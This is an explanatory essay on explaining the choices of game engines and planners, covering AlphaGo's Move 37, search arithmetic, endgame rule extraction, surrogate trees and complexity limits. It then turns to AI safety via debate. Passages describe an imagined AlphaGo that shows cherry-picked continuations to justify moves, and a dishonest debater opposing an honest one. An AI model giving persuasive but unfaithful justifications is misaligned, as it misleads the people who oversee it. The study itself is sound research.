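# Explaining the decisions of game-playing and planning systems in words

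## How does a system choose without verbal rules, and what would explain its choice?

Programs that play chess, Go or poker choose their moves by calculation, as do many planning systems that steer robots or draw up schedules. Players call such a game program an engine. It scores positions, searches through possible moves and replies, and usually picks the move with the best score. In the strongest engines, the scores come from neural networks, which are large collections of numerical weights that training adjusts over millions of examples. Nobody writes down the principles by which such a network scores a position, so there is no rule to look up when someone asks why the engine moved its bishop.

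Students of a game hope to learn from engines that play better than any teacher, broadcasters need to explain moves to their viewers, and engineers who let a planner control expensive equipment want to know what its choices depend on. Researchers have therefore tried to explain these systems' choices in ordinary language. Writing an explanation is much easier than checking it, because a sentence can describe a good move accurately and still have nothing to do with why the program played it.

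### Move 37

A move played in Seoul on 10 March 2016 made the problem famous. AlphaGo, a Go program from the London laboratory DeepMind, had won the first of five games against Lee Sedol, a professional with 18 world titles. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo placed a black stone on the fifth line from the right edge, diagonally next to a white one. Go players call this a shoulder hit, but they rarely play one so far from the edge at that stage. One commentator thought it was a mistake. Lee took nearly fifteen minutes to reply, and AlphaGo won the game and later the match, 4–1.

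During the game, David Silver, who led the project, understood the move no better than the spectators did. According to *The mystery behind AlphaGo's Move 37* (2016), he went back to the control room afterwards and looked up the figures. AlphaGo had estimated a one-in-ten-thousand probability that a human would play there. Google repeated the figure after the match, and gave the same one for the move that turned the fourth game in Lee's favour.

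The figure of one in ten thousand came from AlphaGo's policy network, which takes a board position and gives each legal move a probability. (More broadly, a policy is a system's whole mapping from situations to actions.) *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes how the network was trained on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict the move a strong human had played in each. On positions outside its training set, it predicted the human's move correctly 57% of the time. The figure therefore estimates how likely a strong human was to play the move and doesn't measure the move's quality. The team also had a stronger policy, improved through self-play, but the one trained to imitate humans worked better inside the search. They presume this is because people pick a diverse range of promising moves.

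The value network judges the quality of a position by outputting a single number, the expected result of the game. It was trained on another 30 million positions, each from a separate game that the program had played against itself. The only training signal was who won, with +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end. *The mystery behind AlphaGo's Move 37* mistakenly describes the training as a reward for territory. A reader who believes this will explain AlphaGo's moves by the points they gain, but a program trained only on winning will give up points whenever that makes the win more certain.

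The search combines the policy and value networks. A Go position has around 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can examine every continuation. Google Research's *AlphaGo* describes how the policy network narrows the search to likely moves, while the value network shortens it by estimating the winner without playing to the end of the game. The search builds a search tree, a branching record of the moves and resulting positions it has examined. The principal variation is the predicted sequence of best moves for both sides. In AlphaGo, it is the path the search has visited most.

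### Engines with written rules

Older engines had more words in them. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on an evaluation function that people had written by hand. So, for many years, did Stockfish, the strongest conventional chess engine. Its code contained separate entries for doubled pawns, trapped pieces, rooks on open files and dozens of other things a chess teacher would recognise, each with a number that a programmer could argue about and change. Silver told MIT Technology Review's *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019) that a module at the heart of Stockfish amounted to "According to humans, this is a good position or a bad position." He contrasted it with AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, which learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi purely by playing itself. In one game that Silver describes,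 AlphaZero gave up four pawns in a row and offered a fifth while Stockfish's evaluation had Stockfish comfortably ahead. (Stockfish has since moved to a neural network as well.)

A chess engine with a handwritten evaluation can list how much each feature of a position, such as an extra pawn or an exposed king, adds to or subtracts from its score. That list doesn't necessarily explain the engine's move, because the position it describes is often many moves ahead, and the search reached it only after discarding an enormous number of others. "The rook ends up on an open file" may be true of that later position but a poor account of why the engine preferred this move to the next best. Still, a person can read how the engine scored the position at the end of every line it searched, whereas AlphaGo gives only a number with no such breakdown.

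Silver and colleagues report that when AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, it evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov, but chose them better and judged each more precisely. AlphaGo's search tree is therefore smaller, and more of its decision depends on the learned part of the program, which is not expressed in words.

### One step of the search

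How the program divides its attention between moves is quite simple arithmetic. For each legal move in a position, AlphaGo stores a few statistics and then examines the move with the highest score on this formula:

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

- Q is the average result of all the look-aheads that have gone through this move so far.
- P is the probability that the policy network gives the move, which researchers call its prior.
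- n is the number of times the search has already tried the move from this position.
- N is the total of those counts over all the moves available in the position.
- c is a constant that sets how much the search explores.

The search scores each move by adding two terms. The first, Q, is higher for moves that have led to good results so far. The second is a bonus for moves that the policy gives a high probability but the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as n, the number of times the search has tried the move, grows. AlphaZero later used the same rule with small changes.

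Suppose values run from 0 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, c is 1.5, and the search has made 100 visits in total. Two of the available moves look like this:

| Move | Q | P | n | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.52 | 0.5 | 60 | 1.5 × 0.5 × 10 / 61 ≈ 0.12 | 0.64 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.1 | 9 | 1.5 × 0.1 × 10 / 10 = 0.15 | 0.70 |

B scores higher, so the search examines B next. It applies the same formula at each later position until it reaches the edge of the tree. AlphaGo evaluates the position there in two ways. The value network estimates its value, and a much cruder policy, which picks a move in about 2 microseconds compared with the full network's 3 milliseconds, plays the game out to the end for both sides. The program averages the two results and uses that average to update Q for every move along the path. If the average is 0.35, B's Q drops from 0.55 to 0.53, its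 score comes to about 0.67, and the search will try B again before returning to A.

When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits, which may not be the one with the highest Q. If time had run out at the table above, the program would have played A, with 60 visits to 9, although B had the better average. If the search had continued with both averages fixed and no other move interfering, B would have caught up with A in visits only at about 800 each. The true explanation for choosing A over B is roughly that B looked slightly better but on little evidence, the policy had sent most of the early search to A, and there wasn't time to gather more evidence on B. I don't think many chess or Go commentators have ever given a reason like this.

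DeepMind's teaching tool gives AlphaGo's win rates for some 6,000 opening sequences. SiliconANGLE's *Learn Go tips from Google DeepMind’s champion AI, AlphaGo* (2017) noted with surprise that here, too, AlphaGo does not always choose the move with the highest win rate. This can happen when a system chooses moves by visit count.

Move 37 had a prior of 0.0001. With that prior and the constant from the example, an untried move has a bonus of only 0.015 after 10,000 visits to the other moves, and it takes a million visits for the bonus to reach the 0.15 that B had after a hundred. The bonus can hardly explain the choice of move 37, so Q must. Bailey (2017), in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, reasons the same way from the published design. She adds that the crude playout policy had learned from human games, so the high rating probably came from the value network, which had learned from self-play.

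This is an outsider's inference from incomplete information. Silver and Google gave the prior for move 37 but no Q or visit count. The program also rescales the policy's probabilities before the search uses them, so the P in the formula may not have been exactly one in ten thousand. The published design describes the version that beat Fan Hui, which was weaker than the one Lee faced. Bailey found nothing in the paper to guarantee that the search tries every legal move at least once. She concludes that AlphaGo could easily have played a different move, because both its training and its search involve chance.

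Silver and colleagues published a much fuller record for another move, from an informal game against Fan Hui. They print the same board several times, showing the value network's estimate for each possible next position, the search's averages from the value network alone and from the playouts alone, the policy's probabilities, the share of the search that each move received, and the principal variation. Fan Hui did not reply with the move the program expected, but said after the game that he preferred it. This is about as good a record of what went into the decision as one could ask for, but a Go student could study it for an hour and still not know the purpose of the program's move.

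### What an explanation might be for

Whether that record counts as an explanation depends on what the person asking wanted. Some readers want to predict what the engine will do in other positions. Others want a contrastive explanation, which answers "why this action rather than that one?" for a particular alternative. A student mostly wants to play better. Fidelity, which many papers call faithfulness, is how far an explanation agrees with what determined the choice. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation sounds to a reader, whether or not it has fidelity.

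A single chess move can show how these differ. After 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5 a6 4.Bxc6 dxc6, White has traded a bishop for the knight that guarded Black's pawn on e5, and the pawn now looks free to capture. An engine playing White might castle instead of taking it.

Many annotators would explain the engine's decision to castle by writing "White brings the king to safety," which is plausible, since castling generally does that. But a club player will ask why White didn't take the pawn. After 5.Nxe5 Qd4, the black queen attacks both the knight and the pawn on e4, and Black wins the pawn back. This answers the contrastive question of why the engine castled rather than took the pawn, and king safety has little to do with it. The explanation depends on the alternative, though. White could also have played 5.d4, a respectable move, and the queen's double attack doesn't explain why the engine castled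 instead of playing that.

The two sentences also lead a reader to different predictions. Someone who has learned only about king safety will expect the engine to castle in other games, and will often be right. Knowing about the queen lets a reader work out what happens next in this game. Now that White has castled, a rook on e1 can pin the black queen against its king if the queen captures on e4. Capturing on e5 is therefore a real threat, and the engine will probably do it if Black ignores the threat.

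Both sentences describe chess rather than the engine, and they would be equally true if the program had picked its move at random. Perhaps its policy favoured castling because thousands of its training games included it, its values for castling and for 5.d4 were almost identical, and its search stayed close to the moves the policy favoured. In that case neither sentence has much fidelity. Testing this would require an intervention, such as altering the position so that the queen's double attack no longer works and checking whether the preference for castling changes. "Castle early" is good advice for a beginner whatever part it played in the engine's choice.

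Published commentary tends to mix a program's output with human explanations. In DeepMind's *Challenge Match*, a commentary on the last game against Lee, a human annotator writes that White's 26th move, played by AlphaGo, protected the corner while reducing Black's prospects at the top, and then gives the program's win rate as 56%. Only the percentage comes from AlphaGo. Putting it next to the annotator's reason makes the reason seem better supported than it is, because a 56% win rate is compatible with many different explanations of the corner play. The reason may well be right. Language models can now produce comments of this kind in bulk, which makes it more important to know where the words came from.

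"Why move 37?" is about one position. "How does AlphaGo play?" is about the policy in the wide sense, the mapping from every situation to an action, so an answer has to hold for positions that nobody has seen yet. A short statement can answer one of these questions but not the other. "It prefers a safer win to a bigger one" is true of AlphaGo in general, since it follows from the training signal, and it makes sense of the slack-looking moves the program played late in games it was winning. But it doesn't explain why AlphaGo chose the point it did on move 37, when about 325 were empty. The double attack on e5 and e4 is an exact explanation for one position but nearly useless for the next game. Poker programs randomize on purpose, so there may be a reason only for the strategy as a whole, not for each action.

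### The part that can be shown and the part that can't

In 2022 the AI researcher Jan Kulveit used AlphaGo to argue that there are limits to how transparent good reasoning can be. If AlphaGo had to justify a move, he wrote, its search would provide a naturally readable argument, because it consists of a sequence of board positions. But the network's output resembles a feeling about how promising a position is, and it depends on the combined experience of a huge number of games. An explanation of the move could therefore include the search but not the network's evaluation, which is the most important part of the reasoning.

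He then imagined a modified AlphaGo that meets the demand anyway. It takes the network's evaluation of a position, finds a few sample continuations in which the game turns out as predicted, and shows those. A human would probably find them convincing. But because the program selected the samples for agreeing with the network, they don't show why the network rated the position as it did, and the person gains only what Kulveit called a completely superficial understanding. In the terms above, the samples are plausible but lack fidelity.

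Kulveit thought people do this too. Someone reaches a conclusion by trained intuition, then produces a respectable argument for it, and keeps the conclusion even after an opponent demolishes the argument. One test of whether a conclusion rested on an argument is therefore whether the person still holds it once the argument is refuted. Kulveit also worried about the effects of insisting on reasons. A Go master who plays only the moves he can best justify will become a weaker player, and a listener who refutes the weak stated argument may reject the sound judgment behind it.

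One of the people who replied to him objected that the contrast between search and network was overdrawn, since a full search tree is as far beyond human reading as a full list of the network's arithmetic. The answer was that a tree, however large, breaks down into specific sequences of positions, each readable on its own, and one can prune it to a size that a person can take in. No comparable way of cutting down the network's arithmetic leaves readable pieces.

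That seems right about trees, but it doesn't weaken Kulveit's argument much. Pruning by visit count keeps the lines the search explored most, and so avoids the cherry-picking in his imagined case. A reader can follow those lines to their ends and see which replies the program examined closely. But each line still ends in a position with a number attached, half of it from the value network, so the question "why is this good?" now applies to a position a dozen moves later. When a chess combination ends in checkmate, the last position needs no further justification, and the pruned tree is a complete explanation. For a quiet move like move 37, the explanation depends almost entirely on the evaluations at the ends of the lines.

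Another reply came from a chess player who uses engines to study puzzles. When he doesn't understand a solution, he tries his own idea against the engine and watches it fail, until the position makes sense. He suggested that someone who doubts one of AlphaGo's moves could likewise propose an alternative and have AlphaGo play the game out from there. The answer to every question would, in effect, be that the alternative loses. This would provide contrastive explanations on demand without anyone having to interpret the network. He acknowledged that each question may require an entire game's worth of computation and lead to further questions, and that the engine only shows that one move beats another. The human still has to generalize from the examples and work out which concept he was missing.

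Someone else pointed out that Go is harder than chess in this respect, because the benefit of a good move can take a hundred moves to appear, and a gain of two points is already a lot. A player who loses by two points a hundred moves later learns very little about the original choice. Another commenter thought Kulveit had overlooked KataGo, a newer Go engine that reports the expected score as well as the best move. An expected loss of three points is certainly easier to learn from than a small change in win rate, but a person still has to work out why the move loses them.

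A deeper problem with playing out alternatives is that it shows whether a move is good, not why the program chose it. The two are easy to confuse while the program plays well, but the difference becomes clear when it blunders, as AlphaGo did in the fourth game. Lee's 78th move, a wedge into the middle of Black's position, was the other one-in-ten-thousand move in Google's account. AlphaGo replied badly while estimating its chance of winning at about 70%, and that estimate collapsed only some eight moves later. Playing the game out from there would show that the reply was a mistake, but not why AlphaGo made it.

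Aja Huang of DeepMind said later that AlphaGo's policy network had not rated Lee's move as likely and had failed to guide the search to the right continuation. If he is correct, "the program hardly searched that move beforehand, because people rarely play such moves" is a fair explanation of the blunder. It is faithful, fits in a sentence, and lets an opponent predict where else AlphaGo might go wrong. So Kulveit's argument doesn't rule out all true short explanations. This one works because it concerns how the search divided its effort, which the program records. It doesn't explain why the value network rated Black's position highly in the first place.

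Earlier work in psychology supports his comparison with human intuition. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed evidence that people often misreport the causes of their own judgments. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None gave its position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly all denied that it had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked for their reasons tend to offer a theory of what would plausibly cause such a choice. A grandmaster annotating his own game may be doing the same, so even a word-for-word match between an engine's explanation and expert commentary may show only that the explanation is plausible.

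## Could the whole strategy be written as a short set of rules?

Kulveit's argument was about explaining one move at a time, so a description of the whole policy might get around it. If a few dozen rules reproduced every choice a program makes, the rule that applied in a position would explain the move there, and nobody would have to interpret the network. Chess endgames are the natural place to try this because only a few pieces remain, computers have worked out perfect play for many of these endings, and researchers can check proposed rules against every possible position.

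### Perfect play from a table

An endgame tablebase lists every position that a given set of pieces can form, with the result under best play. A computer builds the table backwards from the checkmates. It marks the positions from which one side can move into a checkmate, then those from which the other side cannot avoid a marked position, and continues this way until it finds no more positions to mark. Playing from the finished table requires no search or evaluation, because the machine only looks up the position.

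In the late 1970s, Ken Thompson built a table of about four million chess positions with king and queen against king and rook. The side with the queen should win nearly all of them, and masters normally do. Thompson invited some International Masters to demonstrate the win while his machine defended with the rook. *One-way Explainability Isn't The Message* (2022) quotes an account by the machine intelligence researcher Donald Michie, in which the masters were "left grasping air" as the machine kept making moves they found bizarre, such as separating the rook from its king.

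Each of these moves was chosen because no other move would delay defeat longer. This explanation is short, true and completely faithful. But knowing it beforehand wouldn't have helped the masters, because nobody can tell which move delays defeat longest without the table or an enormous calculation. Other tables contain wins that are even harder to follow. *Multilinear Algebra and Chess Endgames* gives the best play from a position that takes 243 moves to win, and a student who asked about the hundredth move would learn only that no other move wins faster.

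### Compressing the table into rules

In 1979, Ross Quinlan tried to condense such tables, using the endgame of king and rook against king and knight. His program, ID3, builds a decision tree, a series of tests in which each answer leads to another test or to a verdict. A person first chooses the attributes that describe a position. ID3 then builds a tree that classifies a small sample of positions correctly and checks it against the rest. If the tree gets any wrong, ID3 adds some of them to the sample and starts again. It stops when the tree classifies every position in the table correctly.

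Some of these trees are easy to read. One of Quinlan's simpler problems had seven attributes and 647 cases. Its tree first tests whether the rook, the knight and the knight's king stand in line, whether the rook bears on the king, and whether it bears on the knight. If any answer is no, the knight's side is safe. Otherwise the tree compares distances between the pieces. A chess player can see why these tests matter, since a rook in line with two enemy pieces threatens to win one of them.

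Quinlan went on to harder questions, such as whether the knight's side was lost within two or three plies (a ply is one move by one player). Masters recognise these patterns at a glance, but programmers had found them almost impossible to code by hand. The new trees were correct and very fast. Shapiro (1983), in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, credits Quinlan with rules that ran five times as efficiently as the best hand-written ones. But chess experts had trouble understanding the trees, which *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020) attributes to the trees' complexity.

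Michie wrote that a program that decides well but can't explain itself in terms an expert can relate to may be very valuable software, but it is not an expert system. Shapiro gives an example of the harm such a program can do. Productivity at a Hoogovens steel mill dropped abruptly in 1975, after the company installed a highly automated control system. An 18-month study found that the operators did not fully understand the control programs. They intervened only once something was clearly going wrong, which was so late that the mill produced less than plants with traditional controls.

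Shapiro, who worked on a project of Michie's, proposed a remedy, which he called structured induction. A chess expert first breaks the problem into subproblems. ID3 then builds a small decision tree for each of them, and the result of one tree serves as a single test in the tree above it. Shapiro limited each tree to seven tests.

He tried this on an ending that none of his chess books covered. White has a king and a pawn on a7, one step from becoming a queen, against a king and rook. It is White's move, and the task is to decide whether White wins. His analysis starts from the idea that White wins unless something delays the promotion and Black can use the delay. He found five kinds of delay. In one, the rook gives check from the far end of the a-file, the white king has to step aside, and the rook takes the new queen behind it.

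| | With the expert's structure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trees | 9, on four levels | 1 |
| Total nodes | 108 | about 96 (average of 50 runs) |
| Training examples needed | 61 | 175 |
| Correct, out of 209,718 positions | all | all |

Shapiro's nine readable trees are slightly longer in total than the unreadable version, so size alone can't explain why people couldn't follow Quinlan's trees. Shapiro's are easier because each deals with one question, such as "is there a threat of checkmate?", and a person can follow it without keeping the other eight in mind.

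Most of that clarity came from the expert. When Shapiro gave ID3 the same 61 examples without the division into subproblems, the resulting trees averaged 154 nodes and were right only 72% of the time. Answering "White wins" every time would have scored 62%. Shapiro estimated that 84% of the solution's classifying power came from the structure. So people wrote most of the explanation, rather than extracting it from the table, and the algorithm filled in the details and exposed the mistakes.

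The exceptions took up much of the work. After about four weeks, Shapiro had rules that misjudged 1,918 positions, less than 1% of the total. He and Danny Kopec, a chess master, spent another six weeks cutting that to 15. They corrected those in under two hours once they had a table to check against, helped by a feature that printed the path through the trees in English. In a simpler ending, king and pawn against king, dropping two tests for special cases cut one of the trees from 17 nodes to 13. A teacher would surely prefer the shorter tree, which was still right in 99.998% of positions.

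Shapiro also noticed that a tree can classify a position correctly for the wrong reason. In one position White's king is on a8, boxed in by its own pawn, and the black rook has just given checkmate. The rules correctly classed this as not won for White, but on the grounds that a king on a8 delays the pawn's promotion. The printed comment would have reported the tree's reason accurately, but any chess player would have found it absurd.

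The count of 108 nodes also omits the program code inside each test at the bottom of the structure. Shapiro tried to keep each test to one screenful, but one grew to 55 lines before he turned it into a subproblem of its own. The trees are also less than a strategy because they only judge whether White is winning, and a player in a won position still needs a move that makes progress. As a later goal, Shapiro suggested rook and pawn against rook, which has one more piece. A. J. Roycroft, a leading scholar of endgames, assured Shapiro's group that even the greatest experts could neither explain that ending nor play it reliably.

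### Copying a network into a tree

Most games are too large for a table, but a trained network can supply the right answers instead. Researchers then train a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the network. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) developed VIPER, a well-known method for making decision trees this way, so that they could prove safety properties of the trees.

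The obvious approach is to record the network's own games and fit a tree to its choices. The trouble is that the tree will make small mistakes, and these lead to situations the network never got into, for which the tree has no examples. VIPER avoids this by letting the tree make its mistakes during training:

1. The network plays some games. The program records each state together with the network's action, and fits a first tree to these records.
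2. The tree plays some games itself.
3. For every state the tree reached, the program looks up what the network would have done there and adds the pair to the records.
4. The program draws a new training sample from all the records, in which states where a mistake could be costly appear more often.
5. It fits a new tree to that sample and goes back to step 2. After a set number of rounds it keeps the tree that performs best.

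The weight of a state s in step 4 is

V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the expected result if the network plays on from s, and Q(s, a) is the expected result if it takes action a first and then plays on as usual. The minimum is over all available actions, so the weight measures how much the worst one would cost. Suppose that in a bat-and-ball game the ball is about to pass the paddle. The network's move has a value of 1 and the worst move a value of −1, so the weight is 2. When the ball is far away, the same two values might be 0.50 and 0.48, for a weight of 0.02. The sample will favour the urgent state by a factor of a hundred.

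This weighting produces good players but tends to reduce fidelity. Bastani and colleagues construct a corridor in which the policy "always go left" agrees with the expert in every state except the one where the expert turns off to collect the reward, so the policy earns nothing. "Always go right" disagrees with the expert almost everywhere but earns nearly the full reward at the other end. The policy that goes right is therefore the better controller, although someone who wants to know how the expert behaves would learn much more from the one that goes left.

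VIPER does train its trees on the network's choices, so they won't usually differ from it this much. But the training puts little weight on matching the network when all the available actions are almost equally good, and those are often the choices that puzzle people. An engine's decision to castle rather than play 5.d4 would get a very low weight if both moves kept the same advantage and no legal move were much worse.

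The trees do play well:

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole (keep a pole upright on a moving cart) | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah (make a simulated two-legged body run) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

For Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues gave the tree seven numbers, such as the ball's position and speed, rather than the screen image. VIPER needed 127 nodes to score 20 and six times as many to reach the perfect score of 21. An older method without the weighting needed 7,967 nodes to reach a perfect score.

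A tree of 769 nodes has 385 possible endings, far too many to keep in mind. But no path through it is longer than 16 tests, so each decision has an exact and fairly short trace. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same distinction, noting that one can always work out which tests led a VIPER tree to an action, but that a person can't use a deep tree to work out the actions without a computer. Even the short trace isn't what most people mean by a reason, because it lists comparisons between measurements and thresholds but not their purpose.

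A surrogate can mislead, as one did in a simplified version of Pong. The 31-node tree scored perfectly over 50 test games. Bastani and colleagues then used a theorem-proving program and found that when the ball starts near the edge, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. The network did not fail in that case, so anyone who had studied the tree to find the network's weaknesses would have found one that the network didn't have. They repaired the tree by adding one test at the top and proved that the repaired tree never loses. They could not prove the same of the network, which may have flaws of its own.

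*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) improves on the size of VIPER's trees, finding that they don't offer the best available trade-off between size and performance, and *MAVIPER* (2022) extends the method to several agents acting at once. In *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* (2024), Pálsson fitted a much simpler surrogate, a weighted sum, to the network of the chess engine Stockfish and read estimated piece values from the weights. Beginners learn a rule of this form. The weighted sum describes the evaluation's general tendency but can't account for a move that gives up a piece for an attack.

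One way to make a surrogate perfectly faithful is to switch off the network and let the tree make the decisions. In the half-cheetah task, this lowers the score by about 4%. That could be a good trade for a safety-critical controller, provided the tree stays small enough to be worth reading. In chess or Go, the tree would have to replace the search as well as the network, and those games are far harder than any task in the table.

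### What complexity theory rules out

Perhaps a short set of rules for chess strategy exists and nobody has found it. The most directly relevant mathematical result is from 1981, when Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that generalized chess is EXPTIME-complete. Generalized chess uses a board of n by n squares, with more pieces on larger boards and no rule that ends long games in a draw. The problem is to decide whether White can force a win from a given position. EXPTIME contains the problems that a computer can solve in time that grows at most exponentially with the input's size, and "complete" means that generalized chess is as hard as any of them.

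Some problems in EXPTIME provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. It follows, without relying on any unproved conjecture, that generalized chess has none either. So no single set of rules can judge every position correctly on boards of every size and also run in polynomial time. This theorem limits only speed, so a correct set of rules can still be short. "Try every continuation and see who wins" is a complete method for judging positions, but it takes far too long.

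The result depends on leaving out the rule in real chess that lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. With a rule like that, games can't go on for exponentially many moves, and the problem falls into PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Most theorists believe that the hardest problems in PSPACE have no fast algorithm, but nobody has proved it. The theorem also doesn't exclude a separate rulebook for each board size.

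The theorem proves nothing about the ordinary 8 by 8 board, because it is about how the work grows as boards get larger. The ordinary board has a finite number of positions, so a large enough table could in principle hold the answer to each, and looking one up would take a fixed time. Nobody has such a table, and *Solving chess* describes the game as unsolved and unlikely to be solved soon, but a short and fast set of rules for it would not contradict any theorem.

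A game with a very large number of possible moves can still have a short set of rules for winning. Fraenkel points out that moderately large games of nim have more possible moves than chess, yet nim has a very easy winning strategy. In nim, players take turns removing any number of objects from one heap, and whoever takes the last object wins. The rule is to write the heap sizes in binary and leave an even number of 1s in every column. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5 (011, 100 and 101), only the middle column has an odd number of 1s, so the winning move is to reduce the heap of 3 to 1. A nim program can therefore give a complete reason for any winning move, and a child who knows the rule can check it.

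In *Is Chess ripe for foundational exposition/research?*, a contributor to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics took the 1981 theorem as preliminary evidence that chess is different, and that a large core of tactics will always resist simple analysis. That is a reasonable guess, but the hard positions in such proofs are artificial constructions on huge boards. Shapiro's struggle with four pieces on a standard board is probably better evidence.

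### How long is the full justification of one move?

If we can't explain the whole strategy, we could ask for a complete argument for a single move and calculate its length. Suppose an engine looks d plies ahead, each player has b legal moves at every turn, and the engine gives White's best line the value v. A sceptic accepts the engine's evaluations of the final positions but wants proof of everything else.

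To show that White can get at least v, the proof needs only one good move at each of White's turns, but it has to answer every reply that Black could make. To show that White can't get more than v, it needs one good reply at each of Black's turns and has to cover all of White's moves. The two parts have one line in common, the principal variation. The smallest possible proof therefore has

b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

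final positions, where the brackets mean rounding up and rounding down. This is also the least that alpha-beta search, the standard method in conventional chess engines, can manage when it happens to examine the best moves first. A chess position has about 35 legal moves on average:

| Depth in plies | All final positions | Smallest proof | Reading time at one per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 million | 2,449 | 41 minutes |
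| 6 | 1.8 billion | 85,749 | 24 hours |
| 10 | 2.8 million billion | about 105 million | 3.3 years |

Ten plies is only five moves by each player. The proof is a tiny fraction of the tree and still hopeless as an explanation.

A contrastive question compares the chosen move with one alternative instead of all 34, which saves only about half the work. To show at depth 10 that castling is at least as good as one alternative, the proof has to cover all of Black's replies after castling, which gives 35⁵, or about 52.5 million, final positions. Refuting the alternative adds only 35⁴, or about 1.5 million, so most of the work goes into defending castling.

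A proof of a forced checkmate only has to show that White can force it, because no result is better for White. If every white move is a check, Black may have only one or two legal replies. A mate in five moves with two replies each time has 2⁴ = 16 lines, few enough for an annotator to print them all. This is why solutions to chess puzzles fit in the back of a book. The 243-move win is also forced, but its proof has to cover many more replies.

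An annotator explains a quiet move by writing "Black has no good way to defend the pawn" rather than listing 105 million positions, and trusts the reader to see that most of the 35 replies fail for the same reason. If they do, one argument replaces an enormous number of lines. Can anyone check that they do without going through the lines again?

### Proofs that get shorter with understanding

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this idea on neural networks. They trained very small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to find the largest number in a list. They then looked for proofs that such a network gets at least a certain share of the answers right.

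One can always prove this by running the network on every possible list. With four numbers between 0 and 63, there are 64⁴ lists, or about 16.8 million, and each extra number multiplies the total by 64. Understanding how the network works can allow a shorter proof. If the network gives most weight to the largest number and then copies that number to the output, bounding how much the smaller numbers can interfere may be enough.

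The proof also tests the explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how researchers convert an explanation into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. A good explanation gives a guarantee close to the real accuracy after little computation. If the explanation is wrong about what the network does, the guarantee will be weak, however convincing the explanation sounds. Gross and colleagues found that more understanding gave shorter proofs, and that the tightness of the guarantee could be used to grade fidelity. Few other methods measure length and fidelity together.

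So far it has worked only on toy networks, which had a single layer and lacked components that practical ones have. Gross and colleagues found no way to significantly shorten one part of the computation, which determines what each number contributes to the output. They also say that the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insights. The main obstacle is what they call compounding structureless errors. An explanation never fits a network exactly, and the small leftover errors follow no pattern. A proof has to allow for the worst case of each error, and these worst cases add up over several steps until the guarantee is very weak. They suggest settling for arguments about typical cases. AlphaGo's value network has many layers, and the concept it computes, who is winning at Go, has no simple definition like "the largest number", so a compact proof about it is a very long way off.

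### Checking one path instead of the tree

In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), a human judge looks at only a small part of the full argument, which is not shortened. Two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question, and the judge decides which gave the most true and useful information.

In chess, one debater might claim that castling keeps an advantage for White. The opponent names the black reply that seems most likely to refute this, the first debater answers it, and so on for ten plies. The judge then sees one line and its final position instead of the 105 million final positions in the full proof. The line is good evidence because the opponent chose Black's replies to win the debate. If castling were a mistake, a strong enough opponent would have played a reply that showed it. The chess player who answered Kulveit by trying his own ideas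 against an engine was doing something similar, as the weaker debater.

A false claim survives if neither debater is strong enough to find the refutation. The judge must also be able to assess the last position. Like that player's experiments, a debate about castling tests whether the move is good but doesn't explain why the engine chose it.

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory to show how much debate could help a judge in principle. A judge with polynomial time who hears a single argument can settle questions in NP, where a correct answer has a proof short enough to check. With two debaters who play perfectly, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE. This class includes chess on large boards if the length of games is limited. As far as anyone knows, it doesn't include Fraenkel and Lichtenstein's version, where a game can last for exponentially many moves, too many for the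 judge to read even one line of play.

In their much more modest experiment, the judge was an image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from a few pixels. When two competing agents chose the pixels, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. This shows that competition can pick out useful evidence for a weak judge. It is little evidence of how well people would follow an argument about chess, let alone one about a subject where nobody can test the argument by playing out the moves.

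Another problem, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, is that the original scheme assumed an honest debater able to simulate exponentially many steps. In chess, that debater would have to know the result of the whole tree to be sure of choosing the right branch. They designed new protocols and proved that, with idealized debaters and judges, the honest side can win using a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest opponent who can use exponentially many.

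Presentation, as well as substance, may sway human judges. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), whose title gives its conclusion, generates the debaters' turns from instructions that fix each speaker's evidence and conclusion and vary only the style used to connect them. This design can separate the effect of the wording from that of the facts. Buhl (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, sets out what a safety argument based on debate would have to establish, including that a system that does well at debate is mostly honest, and lists open research problems that must be solved before such an argument could be convincing.

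## Which features of a position can be shown to drive the choice?

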